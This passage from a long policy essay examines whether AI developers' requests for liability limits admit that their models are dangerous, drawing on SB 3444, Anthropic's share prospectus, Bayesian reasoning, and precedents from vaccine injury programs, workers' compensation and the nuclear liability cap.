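Bessent comes closest to making the concession argument outright. David Sacks drew nearly the opposite conclusion about the same companies. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told the labs to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* is critical of Sacks but agrees that liability is a key question, because technology companies have grown for 25 years without properly accounting for the costs they impose on others. Bessent thought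 the companies had revealed a danger, while Sacks thought they were exaggerating one to gain an advantage, and asking for a limit doesn't by itself show which of them was right.

### Have developers asked for a limit?

Few developers have publicly asked for a limit on their liability. OpenAI backed SB 3444 in April 2026 but disowned the bill's safe harbor in May, and its June blueprint may leave room for a conditional one. OpenAI was therefore clearly seeking a limit for only a few weeks, and it denies having endorsed the safe harbor even then.

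People also cite remarks that two OpenAI executives made in 2025. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, released on November 5, that he thought the government "ends up as the insurer of last resort" for AI. He added that he didn't expect it to write policies the way it may for nuclear power. On the same day Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a federal backstop could help finance OpenAI's chips. She soon withdrew the word "backstop" and said the company was not seeking one from the government for its infrastructure.

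In a longer clarification posted on November 6, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers. He said his answer to Cowen had been about a disaster such as a rogue actor using AI to coordinate a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which might do harm on a scale that only a government could deal with. He did not think the government should write insurance policies for AI companies.

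Friar's remark has no bearing on the concession argument, since a lender who isn't repaid is not the victim of an accident. Altman's clarification is relevant because, although he denied making a request, he said openly that misuse of AI could cause more damage than private parties could handle. That is a large part of what people who make the concession argument try to infer from a request.

It is less clear whether Anthropic has asked for a limit. It opposed SB 3444, and the elements Amodei listed for its June 2026 legislative proposal, such as mandatory testing and a government power to block releases, include no limit on liability. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that the company's leaked federal bill was better than no bill, given how much state law it would have preempted. The draft would have limited liability in effect if it preempted negligence suits,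 but not if it preempted only safety regulations.

Trout, Stetler and Allen have all designed public backstops for AI, but as outsiders they cannot make an admission on a developer's behalf. Allen's report for CSIS is also mainly about businesses that use AI. He argues that, for many of them, an activity they cannot insure is in effect prohibited. But a shop's inability to insure its chatbot is weak evidence of whether OpenAI expects to cause a disaster.

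### Other reasons to want a limit

Nearly every company would prefer less liability, however much it expects to owe. American doctors have lobbied for decades for caps on malpractice damages, and California has capped awards for pain and suffering since 1975. Most doctors have malpractice insurance and want the caps largely because premiums are expensive, which shows that people also seek limits on liability they can insure.

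A developer may also fear mistaken verdicts. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that its leaders believe their models have a 1 in a million chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, and that the developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of being held liable for an equally costly disaster its models did not cause. The real danger adds $10,000 a year to the developer's expected liability, and mistaken verdicts add $10 million. Almost all the money a liability shield would save this developer would come from protection against mistaken verdicts.

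A developer that does not fear ruin might still ask for a liability cap, because lawsuits are expensive even for a company that wins. It might also want to reassure lenders, who may refuse a loan if they cannot tell whether its chance of ruin is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

These motives would lead to different requests, so outsiders can test them by looking at what a developer asks for. A developer worried about mistaken verdicts could ask for neutral experts to advise the jury, or for plaintiffs to meet a higher standard of proof. One worried about legal fees could ask for a faster way to dismiss weak claims. SB 3444 would have barred well-founded negligence claims along with the bad ones, so fear of mistaken verdicts doesn't fully explain why a developer would want it.

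The claim that developers cannot insure their liability is better supported, since OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would pay at most a tenth of a $3 billion judgment. But insurance may become easier to get. Semafor compares AI with cyber risk in the 2010s, when insurers suffered massive losses on a risk with little history, then raised premiums, narrowed their policies and largely adapted. A developer that asks for protection in 2026 may therefore be responding to a temporary gap in the insurance market.

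A request for a liability limit is especially poor evidence about the risk of extinction. Bessent connected the request for a shield to an "extinction-level event", but nobody would sue if everyone died, so a developer that feared only extinction would have no use for a shield. Bankruptcy also limits what a company can lose in any disaster, which makes a shield most valuable for losses the company could otherwise pay. One would expect a developer that feared a verdict of $3 billion or $30 billion to support SB 3444.

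### Liability without danger, and danger without liability

A developer's liability depends on what courts decide, and courts can misjudge a danger. In the early 1980s, many American parents sued the makers of the whooping cough vaccine, alleging that it had caused brain damage. Several manufacturers left the market, and in 1986 Congress moved most vaccine claims into a compensation program. Later research did not establish that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage, and traced some cases to a genetic form of epilepsy. The companies had good reason to fear liability for a harm their product apparently did not cause.

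The swine flu campaign of 1976 is a less comfortable precedent for developers. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, who would not supply it until Congress agreed that people would sue the federal government instead of them. Health officials considered the vaccine safe, but it was later associated with roughly one additional case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated. The manufacturers did not know about this danger when they asked for protection, so anyone who took their request as an admission of it would have been right only by luck.

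Health officials also had evidence about the vaccines apart from the manufacturers' requests to Congress, because federal regulators license vaccines on the basis of clinical trials. US law doesn't require developers to get an agency's approval before releasing a frontier model. So a developer can't expect the public to read its request as charitably as officials read the manufacturers' requests, unless it can offer comparable evidence of safety.

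The premise about reciprocity is the easiest to accept for catastrophes, since the ordinary public can't impose a similar risk on a developer. But records of lobbying for a liability limit can't show whether a risk is reciprocal. States with no-fault car insurance restrict drivers' suits against one another, even though the risks drivers impose on each other are about as reciprocal as any.

### What the rules of evidence can teach

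American courts have long experience with lawyers who ask jurors to treat prudence as guilt. Three of the Federal Rules of Evidence restrict the practice:

- Under Rule 411, a plaintiff cannot use the fact that a defendant had liability insurance to prove negligence.
- Under Rule 407, a plaintiff cannot use a repair or other safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence or a defect.
- Under Rule 408, neither side can use a settlement offer to prove or disprove a disputed claim.

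Courts may still admit such evidence for other purposes. For instance, if a landlord denies controlling a staircase, an injured tenant may be able to show that the landlord insured it or later repaired it.

The rules exist partly because the inference of fault is weak. Careful people buy insurance too, and a defendant may offer to settle a bad claim because a trial would cost more. The rules are also meant to encourage insurance, settlement and safety repairs. A shop owner might not add a handrail to the stairs if she thought it would count as a confession. The drafters also worried that jurors who heard about insurance would decide cases on improper grounds, such as the insurer's ability to pay.

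None of the three rules covers a company that asks a legislature for a cap, and the reasons behind them apply only in part. The request is still weak evidence of danger, but legislators are free to give it a little weight. They also have no reason to ignore who can afford to pay, since they must consider that when setting a cap. Little would be lost if companies became more hesitant to ask, because a cap by itself takes money from victims, whereas insurance, repairs and settlements usually help them.

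The incentive argument applies more strongly to warnings. If the public treats every candid statement about danger as a confession, developers will make fewer of them. Lucas (2026), in *Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity*, predicts that lawyers will cite the company's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in litigation. The hearsay rule does not bar a plaintiff from using the defendant's own statements. The warning could help a plaintiff show that Anthropic foresaw disasters of a general kind, but would do little to show that it had built a particular model carelessly.

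### How much should a request change an observer's mind?

A request is informative if a developer that believed in the danger would be much more likely to make it than one that didn't. Made-up numbers can show how this works. Suppose an observer starts out 10% confident that a developer's leaders believe their models pose a real danger of catastrophe. The developer then asks for general protection from lawsuits. The observer thinks there was an 80% chance of such a request if the leaders believe in the danger, and a 60% chance if they don't, since most companies dislike lawsuits. The observer's confidence should rise to

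(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.62 ≈ 13%.

Now suppose the developer asks for a shield that covers only mass casualties. Such a shield would do nothing about copyright suits or claims over bad advice, so a developer that considered catastrophes far-fetched would have little reason to lobby for it. If the chance of the request is 50% for leaders who believe in the danger and 10% for those who don't, the observer's confidence should rise to

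(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.05 / 0.14 ≈ 36%.

Worried and unworried developers are both less likely to ask for the narrow shield than for the general one. But a request for the narrow shield is much stronger evidence that a developer is worried, because a worried developer is five times as likely to make it as an unworried one. A worried developer is only a third more likely to ask for the general shield.

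Whether the 36% is right for SB 3444 depends on why the bill was so narrow. State safety laws such as California's also define catastrophe by the number of casualties or a billion dollars of damage, so the drafters may have followed that model. They may also have thought that legislators would never accept a broader shield. If these explanations raise the chance that an unworried developer would make the request from 10% to 30%, the observer's estimate should be about 16%, not 36%.

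All of these figures concern the developer's beliefs, and the developer could be wrong, so even a revealing request is weaker evidence of the danger than of what the developer believes. Suppose the observer puts the chance of a serious danger at 40% if the developer believes in it and 10% otherwise. Before any request, the overall chance is 13%. The general request raises it to about 14% and the narrow one to about 21%.

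The same reasoning applies to developers that don't ask for a limit. With the original numbers for the narrow shield, an observer who learned that a developer had declined to seek it should lower the probability that its leaders were worried from 10% to about 6%. Anthropic went further and opposed the shield, yet its leaders have described the danger at length. Anyone who judged Anthropic's and OpenAI's fears only by their positions on SB 3444 would have concluded that OpenAI was more worried.

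### What Anthropic told its investors

Direct statements are usually better evidence. Anthropic published its share prospectus (S-1) on October 26, 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to Nolan. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 after an offering that raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

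The most famous passage in Anthropic's SEC filing, quoted at length in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), is more guarded than the headlines suggest. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", both inside the company and elsewhere, that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if people built and ran it without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic reports these concerns here without saying whether it shares them.

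Anthropic went further in other passages. It told investors that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got around them. It also stated that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. This statement is about existing models, and it is much closer to an express admission of risk to others than the sentence about humanity's survival.

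Anthropic warned that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, adds that the company's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that insurers might lack expertise, which is a separate obstacle from a lack of capital.

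*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) presents this as an admission, and it is one, though qualified by "may". Together with the statement about weapons, it provides most of what the concession argument needs, namely a danger to other people and losses beyond what private insurance could pay. Anthropic did not address reciprocity, but the public clearly does not train frontier models.

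### How far to trust a prospectus

Securities law gives companies a strong reason to warn too much. If a prospectus omits a material danger, investors who lose money can sue the company, even if nobody meant to mislead them. A company that overstates a remote danger has much less to fear from the courts. After selling $81 billion of shares, Anthropic could have faced enormous claims over a missing paragraph. A statement in a prospectus that something "may" happen is therefore weak evidence that the company expects it to.

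But Anthropic also wanted people to buy the shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely and concluded that the company had played down the danger "quite a lot", treating most problems with its models' behavior as ordinary engineering matters. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's desire to look like a normal company outweighed its lawyers' caution. The statement about what models have demonstrated is also more trustworthy than the warnings about what they might do, since a company can be sued for inventing a fact too.

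A prospectus is an odd place to look for an account of public danger. The State of AI, a news site, observed before the filing that the rules on risk factors assume the worst outcome is financial. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else. The passage on insurance fits that description. Its purpose was to tell shareholders that they might bear an uninsured loss, and it mentions the people who might be injured only as possible claimants.

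Amodei's essays are more useful here because he wrote them for the public. In June he wrote that misbehaving AI could in extreme cases "even threaten humanity itself". In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He has thus admitted that a catastrophe is possible, while denying that a careful developer must impose a large risk.

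Some critics don't believe Anthropic's warnings. They have long accused the company of "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected Amodei's proposals to revive the charge that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Warnings are easy to issue, so either charge could be true. Actions against a company's own interests are harder to explain as marketing or self-interest. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no specific incident had prompted the decision. The company may have gained some goodwill, but six weeks is a long time in this industry. By opposing SB 3444, Anthropic also turned down legal protection that would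 have been valuable if its warnings were true.

OpenAI gave up very little by comparison when it supported the bill, which is another reason to treat the request as weak evidence. Public statements by developers' leaders are stronger evidence. In 2023 Altman and Amodei both signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If such statements had already made an observer 90% confident that a developer believed in the danger, learning that it wanted the narrow shield would raise that confidence only to about 98%.

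The argument that asking for a liability limit admits the danger is mostly unnecessary for developers that have already warned of the danger publicly. It could matter for a developer that had kept silent about catastrophes and then lobbied for protection from liability for them. But even that developer would have conceded only that it might face liability for a disaster, and an observer would need other evidence to judge how likely the disaster was.

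### What each proposal takes for granted

Supporters of strict liability often make stronger assumptions about the danger than people who want to limit liability do. The Future of Life Institute's bill, for instance, rests on the claim that frontier development is abnormally dangerous. Someone can support a cap while rejecting that claim. The table lists the assumptions each proposal depends on, whether or not its supporters hold them.

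| Proposal | What it has to assume | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | A court might award more than the cap | Whether the award would be correct, and how likely it is |
| Immunity or safe harbor for catastrophes | Somebody might sue a developer over a catastrophe and win, or at least make it pay to defend itself | Whether the developer would be at fault |
| Preemption of state law | State laws could burden developers or conflict with one another | Whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all |
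| State backstop | Losses could exceed what developers and private insurers can pay | How likely such losses are |
| Fee for each large training run | Experts can estimate the danger well enough to charge for it | Whether the danger is large or small |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers might cause harm they could not or would not pay for, and insurers can cover some of it | Whether anyone could insure the worst losses |
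| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | A highly significant risk remains despite reasonable care | Whether developers could pay for the harm |
| Strict liability for AI agents, by comparison with employees | Agents will sometimes do harm even if their developers are careful | Whether any of that harm would be catastrophic |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Small incidents can reveal a chance of much larger ones, and courts can estimate it | Whether the company was careless in the particular case |

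## What would make shifting the risk to the public fair?

If a developer openly admitted that its models impose an uninsurable, nonreciprocal risk on the public, the people at risk would be entitled to ask what they get in return. The admission wouldn't by itself mean that the developer has to stop. The United States allows nuclear power, although private insurers won't cover the worst accidents and the plants' neighbors pose no comparable danger to the owners.

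### Prohibit, or permit and pay

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick describes each person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. A society can prohibit a crossing, or allow it as long as the person who crosses pays full compensation, enough to leave the victim no worse off than before.

Nozick gives several reasons not to allow every crossing on those terms. One is that full compensation gives the victim none of the gains. Suppose a factory would pay up to $1,000 to use a neighbor's land, and the neighbor would accept $100. If the factory can use the land first and pay $100 later, it keeps the whole $900 difference, even though the neighbor might have bargained for half of it beforehand.

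Nozick thinks a society may also prohibit an act because people would fear it even if they knew they would be paid for any injury. A man may think somebody who collected $2,000 for a broken arm got a good deal, but he will still be afraid if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000." Paying only the people whose arms get broken does not compensate the others for their fear.

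Some injuries also cannot be fully compensated, so a rule that allows them only with full compensation in effect forbids them.

Yet Nozick would not prohibit every boundary crossing without consent. People would then risk punishment for accidents, and often nobody can identify the victim in advance to ask for consent. For acts that only risk harm, he lists three options: forbid the act, allow it if the actor pays whoever gets hurt, or allow it if the actor pays everyone exposed. He considers the last option the fairest but enormously cumbersome.

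For AI catastrophes, paying everyone exposed to the risk in advance may be more realistic than compensating victims afterward. In the earlier example, a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills 80 million people. At $10 million per death, it would owe $800 trillion afterward, which it could not pay. Paying all eight billion people in advance for their one-in-a-million yearly chance of dying would cost $10 each, or $80 billion a year, a huge sum but one that companies and governments could imagine paying.

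Nozick is torn about people who could not pay for the harm they might do. He asks, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?" But a person with epilepsy who is banned from driving might never have hurt anybody, and Nozick thinks those made safer by the ban should compensate him for the disadvantage. A frontier developer is much more like another of Nozick's examples, a factory owner who wants to use a very risky but efficient process. Nozick thinks the neighbors can stop the owner without compensating him.

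Nozick concedes that he has no principled way to decide how small a risk must be before people may impose it. Somebody has to judge that trains are worth the danger to passersby and that playing Russian roulette on strangers is not. Nozick's argument begins from a state of nature, a condition without government in which nobody has the authority to make that judgment. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, calls Nozick's solution "radically mistaken" and thinks its failure shows the limits of arguing from a state of nature.

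### Total benefit and individual objections

A government could judge whether the shift is fair by adding up its expected benefits and harms. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a different test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), under which an act is wrong if others could reasonably reject every principle that would justify it. His test compares individuals' objections instead of adding them together.

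Suppose releasing a model would earn 10,000 shareholders $1 million each and expose 10 million other people to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. The gain is $10 billion. The expected harm is 100 deaths, or $1 billion if we value each life at $10 million, so the total benefit exceeds the total harm whether or not the shareholders pay anybody. Under Scanlon's test, an exposed person could object that she bears a risk worth $100 and gets nothing for it. Her objection is strong because the shareholders could pay everyone exposed $100 and still keep $9 billion.

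The test is harder to apply to the 100 people who will die. Before the release, each exposed person faces only a tiny risk, which she might accept for a modest benefit. Afterward, 100 families have a far stronger complaint. If that complaint were decisive, society could hardly build a road. Philosophers who favor Scanlon's approach disagree about which of these two points of view should count. Judging the risk by people's prospects in advance seems more workable, and comes close to Hansson's demand that the system of risks work to each person's advantage. It also allows a bargain, and American lawmakers have made several in which the injured gave up some or all of their right to sue.

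### Workers' compensation

In the early twentieth century, injured American workers had to prove their employer had been negligent, and they often received little or nothing. Under workers' compensation, they lost the right to sue the employer but gained medical care and part of their lost wages, regardless of fault. According to the economic historian Price Fishback, most states adopted the system between 1911 and 1920, and it paid up to roughly two-thirds of wages.

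Workers helped make this bargain. Fishback and Kantor (1998), in *The Adoption of Workers' Compensation in the United States, 1900-1930*, attribute the laws to a coalition of workers, employers and insurers who all expected to gain. Employers then passed some of the cost back to workers through lower wages. A review published by the Independent Institute gives Fishback and Kantor's estimates of the drop as about 2.2% in coal mining, 1.6% in lumber and only 0.3% in the heavily unionized building trades. Many workers therefore paid for much of their own protection, though those with strong unions lost less in wages.

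Workers' compensation covered nearly 150 million jobs and paid $64.1 billion in benefits in 2023, according to Murphy and Welch (2026). They warn in *Workers' Compensation* that their data cannot show whether the benefits are adequate. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, thought they were not. *Adding Inequality to Injury* (OSHA, 2015) estimated that workers' compensation covered only about 21% of the lost wages and medical costs of work injuries. Workers, their families and private health insurers paid nearly 63%, and taxpayers paid the rest. Fewer than 40% of eligible workers applied for benefits. For illnesses caused by work, one study put the share of victims without compensation as high as 97%, partly because such illnesses often appear years later and doctors rarely trace them to a job.

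GBH's *Federal regulators link workers comp failures to income inequality* (2015) describes a decade of state laws that cut workers' compensation benefits or made them harder to get. Workers could not respond by suing their employers, because they had already given up that right in exchange for those benefits. People injured by AI could be in the same position if a legislature replaced their right to sue with a compensation fund and later cut the fund.

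Many employers pay higher workers' compensation premiums if their employees file more claims, which should encourage safety. But OSHA notes that some may avoid the increase by giving the most dangerous jobs to temporary workers, whose injuries count against a staffing agency's policy. A frontier developer could do something similar by moving its riskiest tests to a contractor.

### The vaccine injury program

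Since a 1986 law took effect, people injured by most routine vaccines have had to file a claim with a federal program before suing the manufacturer. They can reject the program's decision and go to court, but the law limits what they can argue there. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design. Parents of injured children were among those who lobbied Congress for this bargain.

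In return, claimants don't have to prove fault. If their injury appears on an official table and meets its conditions, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. HRSA (2025), the federal health agency that runs the program, says it covers medical expenses and lost wages, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, or $250,000 for a death. The program usually pays reasonable lawyers' fees even when the claimant loses.

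By August 2026 the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program had compensated 13,310 petitions, dismissed 13,360 and paid about $5.6 billion, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). These totals understate how often it now compensates people, because more than 4,300 of the dismissals came in 2011 and 2012, when it was clearing thousands of claims that vaccines had caused autism. Pearlman's *Report from the Department of Justice* (2025) shows that the program compensated about 85% of the 1,713 petitions decided between June 2024 and November 2025. Decisions still take two to three years on average. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury, so the program probably pays some people whose injuries had other causes. It is reasonable to accept those payments in order to avoid a trial over each injury.

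The fixed death benefit would look much less generous after an AI disaster. In the earlier nerve gas example, 300 families had claims worth $10 million each. At $250,000 per death, they would receive $75 million instead of $3 billion. Ignoring delay and legal costs, a family would get more on average from the fixed benefit than from suing only if its chance of winning in court were below 1 in 40.

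The federal vaccine injury compensation program gets its money from a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. The rate is the same for a safe vaccine and a riskier one, so the tax gives manufacturers no incentive to make vaccines safer. Federal regulators have to provide that incentive by testing and licensing vaccines.

A separate program shows how weak a substitute for lawsuits can be. It covers injuries from emergency treatments and vaccines, including those for Covid-19, whose makers are immune from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) records 14,760 claims and 8,004 decisions by June 2026, with 149 claims found eligible and 90 paid. Many denials may have been correct, or due to missing records or the one-year deadline, but few people would willingly give up the right to sue for a remedy that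 succeeds in less than 2% of decided claims. Because Congress wrote this program for emergencies, lawmakers may be more likely to copy it if they set up an AI compensation fund in a hurry.

### The nuclear cap in court

People living near two nuclear plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas challenged the cap on nuclear liability, then $560 million. A federal trial court sided with them in 1977. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), the judge found that the cap irrationally placed the cost of an accident on a few citizens.

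The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which judges strike down only if it is arbitrary or irrational. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the Court that Congress could reasonably limit liability to encourage private companies to build reactors. He conceded that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but found this one acceptable because a larger accident was very unlikely and Congress had promised to act if one happened. The Court cited Congress's relief for victims of a 1947 fertilizer explosion in Texas City as evidence that Congress helps in such cases. Congress passed that relief in 1955, eight years after the explosion.

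The trial judge had also worried that the cap would make reactor owners careless. The Supreme Court answered that regulators reviewed each plant in detail and that an accident could bankrupt the utility. Neither answer applies well to frontier AI, since no American agency licenses the models and a disaster might not damage the developer's own property.

The neighbors complained that they got nothing in exchange for their right to full damages. The Court disagreed, because the neighbors would not have to prove fault and could rely on a $560 million fund. An expert had testified that Duke Power could pay only about $200 million before becoming insolvent. If so, the scheme offered victims of a large accident more money than a lawsuit could. The same reasoning counts against a $500 million cap for a developer worth $50 billion, which could pay victims more than the cap allows.

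The neighbors had little say. They argued that without the cap there would be no plants, and so no danger to compensate them for. The Court replied that they had never had a constitutional right to be free of nuclear power, only a right to sue over any harm it did them, and that Congress could replace that right with something else. The arrangement worked well for the claims from Three Mile Island, but no accident has yet tested Congress's promise to pay above the cap.

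The Court said it was "not at all clear" that the Constitution requires a substitute, but it did not decide the question because it considered the nuclear scheme a reasonable one. In 1985 it passed up a chance to settle the question when it dismissed *Fein v. Permanente Medical Group*. A California jury had awarded a patient about $1.3 million, including $500,000 for pain and other noneconomic losses, which a state cap had cut to $250,000. Justice Byron White, dissenting alone, pointed out that courts in California and Indiana had upheld malpractice caps while courts in four other states had struck them down on federal constitutional grounds. North Dakota's supreme court had reasoned that lower medical costs for everyone gave a badly injured patient nothing specific in return for the lost damages.

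The Supreme Court upheld New York's workers' compensation law in 1917, partly because workers received a quick and certain remedy. The law professor Michael Duff notes in *White May Not Be Case to Cite for Workers' Compensation* that the Court has never since addressed how adequate the benefits must be. *Duke Power* also left open whether a nuclear disaster would amount to a government "taking" of private property, for which the Constitution requires payment.

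Courts might therefore uphold a federal cap on AI liability even if it offered victims little, but state constitutions can be stricter. The Illinois Supreme Court struck down malpractice caps in 1976 and 2010 and a broader cap on damages in 1997, so SB 3444 could have faced a serious constitutional challenge in its own state's courts.

### What a fair bargain would need

These precedents suggest five conditions, beyond legality, for a bargain that the people at risk could reasonably accept. The most basic is assured payment without proof of fault, available when victims need it and comparable to what they gave up. An AI scheme would also need a generous rule on causation, or its victims could go uncompensated, like the workers whose illnesses nobody traces to a job.

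Premiums should track risk, so that safer developers pay less, and developers should not be able to shift the cost to a contractor. Because nobody can price catastrophic risk precisely, outside inspection has to serve much of the purpose that lawsuits otherwise would.

The public should also have a say over whether the activity goes ahead. Workers had votes and unions, although no individual worker had a veto. An elected government could hold hearings on the most dangerous AI models and have the power to refuse a release. The public would need better information for this. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a "Public Risk Statement" about costs to outsiders, alongside its prospectus for investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects.

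Finally, people who bear the risk should share in the gains. Nozick argues that air passengers, through the airlines, should pay for the noise they impose on homes near airports. But that only covers the neighbors' losses, and his point about bargaining suggests people at risk could ask for more. A government could collect a royalty from frontier developers and distribute it equally. A 1% royalty on $50 billion of revenue would raise $500 million, or about $1.50 for each American. A meaningful share would have to be much larger, or take another form, such as cheap access to medicines that AI helps discover.

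| Condition | SB 3444 | CSIS backstop | Future of Life Institute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured payment without proof of fault | No; it removes negligence claims and creates no fund | Partly; it provides money, but only after an official certifies that a disaster qualifies | Partly; victims need not prove fault, but the developer may be unable to pay |
| Premiums that track risk | No | Possible, if Congress prices each layer that way | No; it doesn't require insurance |
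| Outside inspection | Optional | Possible, as a condition of cover | No; it relies on lawsuits and civil penalties |
| Public say over whether the activity goes ahead | No | No; Congress would decide only whether to insure it | No |
| Share of the gains | No | No | No |

SB 3444 meets none of these conditions, so it would have taken away victims' claims without giving anything in return. The CSIS plan could meet three, but only if Congress wrote strict terms into it. A backstop with low premiums and no inspections would mostly subsidize developers.

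The Future of Life Institute's bill needs less justification because it tries to make the developer bear the loss. But the public still bears any loss beyond the developer's assets. Compulsory insurance and a public fund would reduce that problem, and annual audits like those in Illinois's SB 315 would provide some of the missing inspection. These measures are compatible, and combining them would produce a much fairer scheme than any of the three. A legislature would still have to decide who can stop a release and what the public gains from allowing it.

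People in other countries would remain outside the bargain. A fairer scheme would at least pay foreign victims on the same terms.

### When nobody would be left to compensate

Some people think that no bargain could justify a risk of human extinction. On Nozick's reasoning, a rule that demands full compensation would forbid an act that risks extinction, because no one could be paid afterward. Nozick suggests that someone facing an ordinary risk of death could sell, while still alive, the right to the payment his estate would receive. This wouldn't work for extinction, because the buyer would die too.

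A developer could instead pay people in advance, as with the $10 each for the pandemic. But it could not confine the danger to people who accepted the money, and some would refuse any sum. Congress has repeatedly revised the nuclear scheme as the industry grew, but no one could correct a bargain that led to extinction. If this is right, only prevention is adequate, and governments should block any model that might plausibly kill everyone until its developer can show that it is safe.

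The best reply is that refusing all such risk also does harm. Nobody can prove that the chance of extinction from a powerful technology is zero, so a ban on any such risk would be permanent. Delay could also cause deaths. Suppose advanced AI would lead to medicines that save a million people a year, and governments postpone it for ten years. Ten million people would die who could have been saved, equal to 1 in 800 of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would save more lives than it loses if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 800, or 0.125 percentage points.

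That is a small reduction if the danger is large. At a 10% chance of extinction, the bottom of Amodei's range for AI destroying humanity, the delay would have to remove only one-eightieth of the danger. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 would conclude that even a delay that removed all the danger would lead to far more deaths than it prevented. The calculation also assumes that the delay reduces the danger, which might not happen if one country stops and a less careful one carries on.

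The reply succeeds against a rule of zero risk, but it doesn't make compensation a substitute for prevention or entitle developers to decide for everyone else. A patient who would die during the delay has a serious objection to it, as a healthy 20-year-old does to the release, and a company that profits from the release is badly placed to judge between them.
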